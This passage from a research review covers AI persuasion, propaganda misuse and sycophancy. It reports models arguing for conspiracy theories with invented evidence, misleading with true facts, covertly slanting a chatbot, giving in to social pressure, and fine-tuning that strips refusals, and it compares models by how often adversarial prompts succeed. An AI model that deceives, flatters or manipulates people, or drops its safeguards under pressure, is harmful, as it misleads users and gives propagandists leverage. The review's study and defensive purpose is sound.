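In the first two studies, the model was about as good at promoting a conspiracy theory as at debunking it. Its guardrails made almost no difference. Ordinary GPT-4o and the altered model each argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers asked them to.

Debunking was more likely to change beliefs by a large amount, an advantage that the averages don't show. In the first study, 16% of people in debunking conversations shifted by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for the theory. The promoting chatbot left many people thinking there might be some truth in the theory, while the debunking chatbot led a smaller number to give it up almost entirely.

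Participants also liked the promoting chatbot better than the debunking one. In both studies they rated its arguments as stronger, found it less adversarial and learned more new information from it. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more. One sentence in the paper, about results pooled across studies, ranks the debunking chatbot higher, but this is probably a wording error. The abstract and the separate results for the first two studies favour the promoting chatbot, and the pooled differences are about the same size as its lead in those studies. The most likely reason for the higher ratings is that people had picked theories they half believed, so the promoting chatbot was agreeing with them, which is a form of influence close to flattery.

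### What an instruction to be truthful changes

In the third study, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. This instruction cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds, to 4.55 points, while debunking worked nearly as well as before. The model also made far fewer doubtful claims, so it could evidently distinguish them from accurate ones.

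Some of the drop came from the model abandoning its task. An earlier version of the paper reports that the model failed to argue properly for the theory in about 15% of these conversations. Often the model began by supporting the theory, then argued against it as accurate facts came in. Belief fell by about 14 points in those conversations.

The remaining rise of 4.55 points shows that a model can mislead people with true statements, which psychologists call paltering. A chatbot might correctly mention that a government once ran secret medical experiments on its citizens, and let the listener conclude that a current vaccine is another. The website that accurately reports burglaries by immigrants and no others misleads in the same way. In the earlier version of the paper, even the most accurate quarter of the promoting conversations, which contained little that a fact-checker would dispute,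 raised belief by 8 to 13 points, depending on the study. Those conversations may have involved theories with more real evidence behind them, so the comparison isn't a fair test of accuracy.

This kind of instruction protects people only if someone other than the operator writes it. A developer could build it into a hosted model, but an operator running an open-weight model would leave it out.

The fourth study tested four newer models, released at around the same time, with the original instructions, which allowed invented evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 argued for the conspiracy theory in 88–97% of conversations. GPT-5.2 refused most such requests, arguing for the theory in only 21.4% of conversations, but was still willing to debunk it.

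### Corrections and sharing

Beliefs acquired this way were easy to reverse. After each conversation promoting a theory, the researchers told participants that the chatbot might have misled them, and a second chatbot went through the first one's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first study and 15.4 in the second, leaving people more sceptical of the theory than they had been at the start.

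Few victims of a real operation would get a correction this good. It came within minutes, from a chatbot that had the full transcript of the first conversation. Participants also had to confirm they understood that they had probably heard false claims. Someone who reads an invented story on a fake news site may never learn that it was false, even if a fact-check is published later. The result shows that the new beliefs were weakly held when the correction arrived, but not how firmly people would hold them after a month of repetition.

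The fourth study also looked at what people would pass on to others, which matters to an operator who relies on readers to spread a story. Participants wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before the conversation and another afterwards, and rated how likely they would be to share each. Five models judged where each post stood on the theory, from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour). The researchers combined the two measures:

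sharing score = (stance − 50) × likelihood of sharing.

A post with a stance of 80 that someone is 50% likely to share scores (80 − 50) × 0.5 = +15. A post equally far against the theory and equally likely to be shared scores −15.

Debunking the theory made the posts people were willing to publish considerably more accurate. Promoting it had little effect on the posts, even though it changed what people privately believed. Perhaps people who have just begun to suspect that the moon landing was faked are reluctant to say so publicly. The posts were imaginary, and the sample excluded committed believers, who may do much of the real sharing. Still, an operator who persuades an uncertain reader can't count on that reader to persuade others.

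### From the experiment to everyday life

All these experiments start with an advantage that an operator doesn't have, because the researchers pay people to pay attention. In practice, the average change across a whole population is roughly

share of people reached × change in those people × share of the change that lasts.

Suppose 2% of a city's voters talk to a chatbot, it shifts their views by ten points, and 40% of that change remains on election day. The average shift across all voters is 10 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.08 points. A propagandist can raise the 2% by buying an audience, but a better model raises only the ten-point shift.

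The experimental conditions also favour persuasion. Costello's team excluded people with firm beliefs, so the 13.6 points apply to the undecided. Goldstein's team used claims that most people had never considered. In most of the experiments, people heard only one side, whereas in an election both sides address the same voters and can use the same models. The debunking results suggest that a second chatbot could undo much of the first one's effect on beliefs.

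Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use with a single, openly persuasive conversation. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice input, and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had an openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

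Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.49 for the single open conversation. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by about one, though the latter estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Part of the explanation is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of the group never saw a mention.

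A short calculation shows how much this matters. Velez and colleagues express the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The hidden campaign's effect was 0.034 standard deviations across the whole group, and it raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, its effect on them was

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

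The open conversation's effect was 0.36, still about five times as large. Limited reach therefore accounts for a factor of two in the difference, and the remaining factor of five must have another cause.

The hidden messages were much weaker. A typical conversation that included them had 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation, and those words appeared in the middle of a discussion about something else. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for these messages received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no further.

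Forgetting probably also explains part of the difference, because people rated their views immediately after the open conversation but often days or weeks after a hidden message. Among those who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the hidden campaign's effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times its overall effect, though these people may have differed from the rest in other ways. But even if only two-fifths of the open conversation's effect remained, as in the British follow-up after a month, it would be about 0.14, four times the hidden campaign's overall effect.

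The chatbot could persuade people when the researchers set the topic. Before the main experiment, they paid the same participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had told to present social media favourably to some of them. Those participants' views became more positive by 0.168 standard deviations, and the difference was still 0.101 three weeks later.

The experiment imitates a company that secretly slants its own chatbot. The operators who published fake news and posts, by contrast, don't control a service that people use every day, but they can choose the subject of every article. None of these experiments followed people who came across machine-written propaganda in their own feeds, so there is no comparable figure for that kind of campaign.

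A chatbot's owner has few chances to influence voters during elections. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's count for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. The people who raise politics are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their minds are usually the hardest to change. But the researchers deliberately gave their chatbot mild instructions and did not train it to persuade, so a determined company could probably have a larger effect.

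More forceful persuasion would have drawbacks. Even the mild version made users see the chatbot as slightly more biased and feel less willing to keep using it or recommend it, though they used it about as much during the experiment. People saw the open conversation as far more of an attempt to persuade them. When the researchers replayed users' messages with the more forceful instructions, a model trained to predict human preferences gave the replies lower scores.

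## Are agreeable models easier to turn to propaganda?

Agreeable models are probably not much easier to turn to propaganda. Most models tested so far write ordinary political persuasion on request, so an operator has little resistance to overcome. Where models do refuse, making them more sycophantic has had little consistent effect on whether they refuse plain requests, though it may weaken refusals when the user applies pressure. No published study seems to have compared models' sycophancy with how readily they write propaganda.

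The argument that agreeable models are easier to misuse has three steps:

1. Training on human approval teaches a model to go along with its user.
2. A model that goes along with a user's false claim will also go along with a harmful request.
3. An operator therefore needs less effort to misuse a more sycophantic model.

*Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of training on human feedback, makes a version of this argument. It describes sycophancy as helpfulness taken to an extreme. Its evidence is that some models refuse a dangerous request made plainly but grant it once the user supplies a harmless-sounding context. But these models may be gullible rather than eager to please, like a pharmacist who hands over a poison because of a forged licence.

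### Does approval training teach a model to go along?

Preference training explains only part of models' sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found that most of it was in place before preference training began, and one of their three models, OLMo 3, became more sycophantic after that training ended. The share of OLMo 3's answers that matched the user's stated opinion rose from 80% to 82% during preference training, then to 94% in a later stage that rewards verifiably correct answers instead of human approval.

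Preference training can also pass on sycophancy unintentionally. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes this happening with seemingly neutral training data. But De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, compared 56 open-weight models and found that instruction tuning usually made large models less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure, though it could make small ones more likely to.

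Raters don't always prefer obedient answers. If they mark down answers that help someone commit a crime, training the model to please them also teaches it to refuse such requests.

### Requests that rest on a false premise

The closest test of whether models will write persuasive but false text comes from medicine. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) chose 50 medicines that have both a generic and a brand name, such as acetaminophen, which is also sold as Tylenol. They asked five models from 2023 and 2024 to write a persuasive letter saying that a medicine had new side effects and urging people to take its equivalent instead. The letter makes no sense, because both names refer to the same drug. Earlier tests had shown that all five models could match the names almost perfectly.

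GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote all 50 letters, and the smaller of two Llama 3 models wrote 47. The larger Llama model rejected the most requests, 21 of the 50. When told they could refuse, GPT-4o rejected 31 and GPT-4 rejected 32. When also told to recall the facts about the drugs first, both rejected 47 and gave the correct reason.

Fine-tuning changed this behaviour too. After training on 300 such requests, each paired with a clear rejection, GPT-4o-mini rejected all of 100 similar requests about cancer drugs, up from 12. The effect extended to requests about singers, writers and places with two names. However, the tuned GPT-4o-mini also rejected five of 20 legitimate requests, and the tuned Llama model rejected eight. A few hundred examples, about as many as it takes to give a model a political slant, were enough to make these models much less compliant.

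The researchers call the original behaviour sycophancy rather than compliance, because the models had the knowledge to reject the premise but went along with what the user seemed to believe. But the request doesn't reveal what the user believes, since a confused patient and a company that wants to discredit a rival's brand could type the same words. In this report's terms, the models were complying with an operator.

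The experiment shows that models will write persuasive falsehoods when nothing about the task looks dangerous. It doesn't show that more sycophantic models do so more readily, because it used the same measurement for sycophancy and for willingness to write the falsehoods. The effect of allowing models to refuse suggests that they wrote many of the letters because they follow instructions by default, which a developer can change without making the model less flattering.

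### Arguing for harm and helping with it

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) found that models were much more willing to do some kinds of harmful task than others. If a general eagerness to please explained harmful compliance, they would be about equally willing to do each kind. The paper's test, the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, measures whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds. One model is told to convince a user of a statement, a second plays a user who doubts it, and a third judges whether each message tries to persuade. The 600 statements are split into six groups of 100, ranging from harmless facts to serious violence. On a sample of messages, the judge agreed with the majority of three human labellers 84% of the time.

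GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 most harmful statements, but it refused all 100 requests for direct help with the same subjects. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade on about 30% of the statements, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused nearly all of them.

GPT-4o's guardrails evidently worked much better against requests to help with a crime than against requests to argue for one. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers changed the model's general instructions as well as the request. But the model's tendency to please people can't easily explain the gap between 59 and zero, since that tendency was presumably the same in both conditions.

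For political propaganda, the results on controversial social and political statements matter more. Only o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused any of these. Olejnik's small models never refused to write partisan replies. If nearly every model already argues for nearly any political position, a more sycophantic one can't be much easier to use for that purpose. GPT-5.2's refusal to promote most conspiracy theories suggests that developers may have tightened some of these limits since.

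The evaluation also suggests that flattery can hinder an operator. When Kowal's team extended the conversations to ten turns, the models tried to persuade less often in later turns. The discussions often drifted into side topics or flattery of the simulated user.

### The StratCom misuse scores

The best-known comparison of models' resistance to misuse comes from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026) reports tests of eight models with automated batches of adversarial prompts, which often use some trick to get past the guardrails. Each model's score is the percentage of prompts that produced an answer the researchers judged to violate policy.

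| Model | Misinformation | Harmful content | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.75% | 0% | 0.91% |
| GPT-5 | 17% | 0.25% | 14.77% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 34.25% | 3.75% | 7.73% |
| Mistral Medium | 47.25% | 11.78% | 10.91% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.75% | 0.5% | 13.63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.25% | 3.5% | 20.91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.25% | 30.5% | 4.56% |
| An uncensored open-weight model | 80% | 74.5% | 10% |

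The centre published the scores in April 2026, but the named models date from 2025. Their developers have since replaced most of them, so the table is a poor guide to the models an operator would find today.

It is still useful for comparing kinds of misuse. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced misinformation for 71% of the prompts, but harmful content, such as advice on weapons or drugs, for only 3.5%. Removing a model's guardrails seems to increase harmful content far more than misinformation. The uncensored model scored more than twice as high as DeepSeek-R1 on harmful content, but only about six points higher on misinformation. Like GPT-4o's behaviour in the persuasion test, this suggests that developers had put much more work into some refusals than others.

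There is also some sign of a general trait. The models rank in roughly the same order on misinformation and harmful content, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders. The correlation between misinformation and toxic language is only 0.14. Eight models are too few for much confidence in either figure, and the shared order could reflect how much each developer invests in guardrails.

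None of this measures sycophancy. The scores are also weak evidence about plain obedience, because only 12% of undisguised requests succeeded across the tests. A model that can be tricked may have weak safeguards without being especially agreeable. The published method is only an outline and doesn't explain how the researchers decided which answers counted as misinformation. A stricter or looser rule could change every score in that column.

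### Are sycophancy and refusal separate traits?

Research on the inside of models suggests that even sycophancy is more than one thing. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared agreeing with a user's mistake, agreeing with a user who is right, and praising the user. For each behaviour, they recorded the model's internal activity on examples with and without it, and calculated

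direction = average activity with the behaviour − average activity without it.

Adding a multiple of this direction to the model's activity makes the behaviour more common, and subtracting it makes the behaviour rarer. The researchers could make each of the three behaviours more or less common with little effect on the other two. The two kinds of agreement had almost the same direction in the early layers but different directions in later ones. Praise had its own direction throughout. The pattern held in several families of models.

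Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test refusal. But if agreement and praise can vary independently, a link between either one and harmful compliance needs separate evidence. Three fine-tuning studies provide some, but their results conflict.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, to answer in a warmer tone. When users stated a false belief, the warm models made about 11 percentage points more errors than the originals. They refused harmful requests about as often as before, which makes this the clearest case of sycophancy rising without a change in refusals.

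However, the warm models did worse on a 125-question test of whether a model promotes conspiracy theories, with an error rate about five points higher. An operator is more likely to want a conspiracy theory than instructions for a crime, so a standard refusal test could miss a weakness that matters for propaganda.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, got a different result with four small open models. After fine-tuning on a public collection of empathetic conversations, three of the four complied with harmful requests more often, with Qwen2.5's compliance rising from 40% to 75%. Fine-tuning on conversations with blunt, sceptical users lowered compliance in all four models, to 36% in Qwen2.5. Cheung and Yang suggest that ordinary empathetic data never shows a model being kind without giving in, so the model learns to give in as it learns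 to be warm.

Their measure of compliance is crude because it counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry", as harmful. A sympathetic answer that apologises and then helps would count as a refusal. The models also had weak guardrails to begin with, which may explain why they lost more than the ones Ibrahim's team trained.

Cheung and Yang also compared the models' internal directions for warmth and for complying with harmful requests. They used cosine similarity, which is near 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. In three of the four models, the similarity was below 0.08 even before fine-tuning. In the fourth, Llama 3.1, it was 0.85, but that model refused almost nothing, so a reliable direction for compliance was hard to find. Fine-tuning for warmth lowered the similarity in every model, including those that became more compliant. A shared direction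 therefore doesn't explain the extra compliance very well.

### The closest test so far

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, measured both sycophancy and refusal in each version of the models they trained. They trained three Qwen3.5 models of different sizes on sycophantic answers, and varied how much sycophancy each version learned. Their method was adapted from research on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activity that correspond to character traits. They added activity associated with sycophancy during training, so that the weights had to change less to produce the sycophantic answers. Once they removed the added activity, the model was less sycophantic than one trained normally on the same answers. Subtracting the activity during training instead made the model more sycophantic.

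Refusal rates on 296 plainly harmful requests were barely related to how sycophantic the models were. In the largest model, the technique cut the share of sycophantic answers by 53.5 percentage points but raised the refusal rate by only 1.7 points. In the smallest, it cut sycophantic answers by 43 points and refusals by seven. Versions with added sycophancy refused about as often as normally trained ones.

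The result changed when the researchers added social pressure to the same requests, such as an appeal to the user's trust in the model. The table shows how much the refusal rate changed under pressure, in percentage points.

| Model size (weights) | After training on sycophantic answers | Regained in a less sycophantic version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | −7.8 | +17.6 |
| 9 billion | −25.3 | +14.5 |
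| 35 billion | −27.7 | +26.4 |

This is the best evidence for a link between sycophancy and misuse. A model trained to please would plausibly give in when refusing means disappointing someone. An operator can easily apply such pressure, so the link can be harmful even if the effect on plain requests is small.

Several details weaken the finding. Half of the training set was ordinary instruction data, which can weaken refusals by itself, according to earlier research that Cheung and Yang cite, so sycophancy may not explain all of the drop after training. The researchers also chose which less sycophantic versions to test, and they describe some recipes as exploratory. If sycophancy were the main cause, the versions with extra sycophancy should have refused noticeably less under pressure than normally trained ones, but the two scored about the same. The harmful requests came from a general safety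 test, so the result may not carry over to partisan articles or slanted news.

### What does a sycophancy score measure?

Any comparison between sycophancy and misuse depends on how researchers measure sycophancy, and they don't agree on a method. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) identifies five approaches, including describing the user to the model, asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, and having another model judge the replies. None of the studies it reviewed examined whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic.

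The commonest measure is the flip rate, the share of correct answers that a model abandons under pressure. De Marez and colleagues show that this mixes two quantities. Before any pressure, a model prefers the correct answer to a particular wrong one by some margin:

margin = log(probability of the correct answer) − log(probability of the wrong answer).

User pressure lowers the margin, and the answer flips if the drop is larger than the margin. Suppose one model gives the correct answer a 95% probability and the wrong one 5%, a margin of about 2.9. If pressure lowers that margin by 2.5, the model still gives the correct answer. Another model starts at 70% and 30%, a margin of about 0.85, so a drop of 1 flips its answer. Measured by flip rate, only the second model is sycophantic, even though pressure moved the first model more than twice as far.

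A model can therefore get a low sycophancy score because it knows the subject well. That knowledge would offer little protection against an operator who wants an opinion piece, since there is no correct answer. The size of the push is probably the better measure for predicting misuse. Yao and colleagues separate the same two quantities. They found that when a user's objection named another answer, most models with later training gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

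The flip rate also depends on the kind of pressure. In experiments by De Marez and colleagues, it was 17% when the user was very unsure of the wrong answer, 47% when the user was very sure, and 55% when the wrong answer came from an expert. Mentioning who the user was, without endorsing an answer, flipped fewer than 1%. Two researchers who chose different wording could easily rank the same models differently.

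*BASIL* (2025) points out that a model that changes its answer may be updating rationally, because a user's statement may contain real evidence. If a user says that the road outside their house has just flooded, a model should revise its view that the road is open. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) objects more generally to summarising a model's behaviour as a single rate of giving in, because the rate doesn't show how the model's position changes.

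Sycophancy is also hard to identify in opinions, because nobody can mark them right or wrong. A model that writes a socialist essay for a socialist and a conservative one for a conservative might be sycophantic, or it might be doing what each user asked.

### How much effort could an operator save?

Even if sycophancy made refusals rarer, it would usually save operators little money. If a model refuses half of an operator's requests and a more sycophantic version refuses a quarter, the average number of requests per draft falls from 2 to 1.33, assuming each new attempt has the same chance of success. At 0.03 cents per request, that saves 0.02 cents per draft, while having a person review the draft costs about eight cents. Software can also recognise refusals easily, so nobody has to read them.

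The saving could be larger on a hosted model, where many refused requests may attract the developer's attention and lead to a ban. It could also matter to an inexperienced operator who gives up after the first refusal.

Sycophancy hardly matters to an operator who can fine-tune the model, because training can directly remove its reluctance to write propaganda. After Kowal's team fine-tuned GPT-4o to weaken its safeguards, its refusal rate when asked to argue for serious harm fell from 9–39%, depending on the subject, to 2% or less. An operator can also start with an uncensored model.

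Sycophancy might still affect how many examples it takes to give a model a political slant. A model that readily adopts its user's opinions could, in principle, also be quicker to adopt those in its training data. GPT-3.5 shifted more than Llama-2-7B in the 2024 fine-tuning experiment, but the researchers didn't measure how sycophantic either model was.

Adopting an opinion during a conversation is also a different process from learning one through fine-tuning, so a model that rarely adopts users' opinions in conversation could still learn a new slant from 100 examples.

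### An experiment that would settle it

To test whether sycophancy makes a model easier to use for propaganda, researchers would need to change how sycophantic a model is and keep everything else the same. Comparing existing chatbots wouldn't be enough, because a developer that works hard on guardrails probably also works on reducing sycophancy. Strong guardrails and low sycophancy would then appear together even if neither affected the other.

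Researchers could start with one model and train three sets of copies on the same questions. One set would learn from answers that endorse the user's mistakes, another from answers that politely correct them, and a control set from answers to users who express no view. The answers should match in length and warmth. The researchers would then check that the copies still had the same factual knowledge, and measure agreement and praise separately. Repeating the process with several models, and with several training runs for each, would show whether any difference was more than chance variation in one run.

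Each copy would then receive the same requests for propaganda, including opinion pieces, articles that mislead with true facts, and invented news. Some of the requests would include social pressure. About 400 independent requests per copy would usually be enough to detect a difference between 50% and 60% compliance.

The researchers should also vary what the user claims to believe. If a copy writes an article against a new railway only for users who say they oppose it, the copy is adapting to their opinions. If it writes the article for everyone who asks, including users who say they support the railway, it is following instructions. The medical experiment couldn't distinguish between these behaviors because its users never stated a view.

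The last part would measure the effort needed for fine-tuning. The researchers would train every copy on increasing numbers of slanted examples until its answers had shifted by a fixed amount, then calculate

effort ratio = examples needed by the control copies ÷ examples needed by the sycophantic copies.

A ratio of 1 would mean that sycophancy makes no difference. If the control copies needed 100 examples and the sycophantic copies needed 50, the ratio would be 2, and an operator would need 50 fewer short texts. A model can write those for a few cents, so even a ratio of 2 would matter less to an operator than a large difference in refusals under pressure.

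## What happens when a model flatters its audience?

When researchers tell a chatbot to flatter people, it leaves them more sure of themselves and, in political conversations, slightly more extreme. Ordinary chatbots also favour their users' views, but there is much less evidence that they harden those views. The broadest experiment so far found that ordinary chatbots brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Flattery strengthens whatever the reader already thinks, which makes it less useful to an operator with a particular message to spread.

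### Taking sides in personal disputes

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often 11 models side with their users. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, and kept only those in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51% of them. The researchers also showed the models statements about harmful or dishonest actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. When the models took a clear position, they endorsed the action 47% of the time.

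Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects of such support. In the first two, people imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either backed or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows the differences, on seven-point scales, between people who got the flattering response and those who got the critical one.

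| Measure | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

People also trusted the flattering chatbot more, by 6–9%, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Many described it as objective or fair. A friendly, casual tone made no difference to their judgment of the dispute, so the influence seems to come from taking the person's side. Telling people that an AI had written the reply lowered their trust in it, but the reply influenced them just as much.

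These figures probably overstate what flattery does by itself. Cheng and colleagues told the other chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so the experiment compares flattery with condemnation. In the real conflicts, people rated how right they had been at roughly 5.2 after flattery and 4.2 after criticism. If they would have said 4.7 without talking to anyone, flattery accounts for only half the gap. The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot for comparison, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval.

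The disputes were also about family and housemates, not politics, and most of the evidence comes from single conversations. One longer project suggests the effects can build up. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks, and concluded that sycophantic AI changes how people approach their closest relationships. If people start to find friends more tiring than a chatbot, they may also hear less from anyone who disagrees with them.

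### Political conversations

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political views, with 3,285 participants in total and the comparison groups that Cheng's team lacked. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their views, another with one that questioned their views, and a third with one that had no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

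Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the flattering chatbot raised the extremity of people's attitudes by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeing chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity. The changes were small. By comparison, a model that argued for a position in Hackenburg's British experiments moved people by about ten points on a 100-point scale, although that scale measured agreement and not extremity.

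The third experiment separated the effects of facts and validation, which flattering chatbots usually combine. Some chatbots backed up their agreement or disagreement with facts, while others only validated people or disagreed with them. People who talked to a flattering chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to a disagreeing one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

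Compliments alone therefore don't seem to harden political views, at least in a short conversation, but one-sided facts do. A flattering chatbot supplies the facts that suit its user, yet people generally regarded it as unbiased and the disagreeing chatbot as highly biased. They also preferred to talk to the flattering one.

### How true examples can mislead a careful reasoner

One might blame these results on wishful thinking, since people like to hear that they are right. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that the same thing can happen to a perfectly logical reasoner. Theirs follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. With only two possible explanations, the rule is

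new odds = old odds × (probability of the example under the first explanation ÷ probability under the second).

Suppose a resident suspects that outsiders commit most of the burglaries in town. For simplicity, the share is either 80% or 20%. The resident gives 80% a probability of 0.6, but the true share is 20%. The resident's odds in favor of 80% start at 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. Learning of a burglary by an outsider multiplies those odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and learning of one by a local divides them by 4.

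An unbiased chatbot picks five cases from the police files at random. Typically, one involves an outsider and four involve locals. The odds fall to 1.5 ÷ 4³ ≈ 0.023, so the resident now gives the suspicion only about a 2% chance of being right. A sycophantic chatbot picks five cases to match what the resident expects, four by outsiders and one by a local. The odds rise to 1.5 × 4³ = 96, a probability of about 99%. All five burglaries really happened, and the resident's only mistake was to assume that the chatbot had chosen them at random.

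Across a whole town of such residents, however, the average belief does not move at all. In the model, people state each explanation as often as they believe it, so 60 in 100 blame outsiders and 40 blame locals, and the chatbot gives each of them examples to match. The chance that a resident's first example is a burglary by an outsider is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Those who see one raise their belief to 86%, and the other 44% of residents lower theirs to 27%. The average is

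0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.273 ≈ 0.60,

exactly where it began. With more examples, about 60 residents become almost certain that outsiders are to blame and about 40 become almost certain that they are not. The town is more divided but no closer to the truth.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a number game. GPT-5.1 gave each person the sequence 2-4-6, and they guessed the rule behind it and rated their confidence in the guess from 0 to 100. They then saw another sequence and tried again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people often guess something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two.

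| How the chatbot chose new sequences | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In another version, the researchers told the chatbot to validate people enthusiastically but didn't tell it which sequences to show, and 11.8% of people found the rule. People using the ordinary chatbot, which had no special instructions, did no better than those using the chatbot told to confirm their guesses, and both groups became more confident. Five times as many people found the rule when they saw random sequences as when they used the ordinary chatbot.

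The effect on confidence is more certain than the effect on discovery. The gap in discovery between the confirming and contradicting chatbots could be due to chance, and the researchers had not planned the comparison between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot. People in the random group were the most likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating. Even in that group, about 70% failed to find the rule, so most people gained only a justified doubt about their guess.

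The United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes another mathematical model with a similar result. In this model, a chatbot approves of an ideal reasoner's idea, which encourages the reasoner to propose a bolder version. The chatbot approves of that too, and the reasoner's confidence keeps growing.

### Ordinary advice can bring people closer together

In a number game, a chatbot can offer little except examples, but when people ask it for advice, it can also raise arguments and facts they hadn't thought of. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) examined about 10,000 such conversations with 1,510 Americans. Their experiment covered 30 decisions, including how much money to share with a stranger, how to invest savings, and whether to support a policy that raises household incomes but causes inflation.

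Each person faced ten of these decisions and first said which way they were leaning. In some cases they then decided immediately. In others they first talked for a few minutes to an ordinary chatbot, or to one with instructions to help them feel confident in their leaning. The researchers measured

divergence = average choice of people leaning one way − average choice of people leaning the other way.

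If a chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already favour, divergence should rise. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected divergence to rise.

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no conversation, even though it was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. The extra-sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less but did not significantly widen it.

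This is probably because 38% of the considerations still pointed the other way. Choices converged more when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments and when it stated more facts. On questions with a correct answer, people also became more accurate.

People may also take some flattery into account. If the resident in the burglary example knew that the chatbot always picked cases to fit the suspicion, the five burglaries would carry no information, and a careful reasoner would stay at 60%. Consistent with this, choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly, who may have learned to expect flattery. People who use AI less often may be easier to mislead.

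Most of the 30 decisions were economic puzzles or games with small stakes, and few involved party loyalty. The experiments by Rathje's team are a better guide to contested political issues. But the team also found no significant increase in extremity from an ordinary chatbot, so the two projects conflict less than their titles suggest.

Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports that the data editor of the *Financial Times* thinks chatbots tend to steer people towards mainstream consensus and expert judgment. That applies to ordinary models, but if an operator has fine-tuned a model to favour one side, the facts it adds to a conversation may favour that side too.

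### Do people want more flattery?

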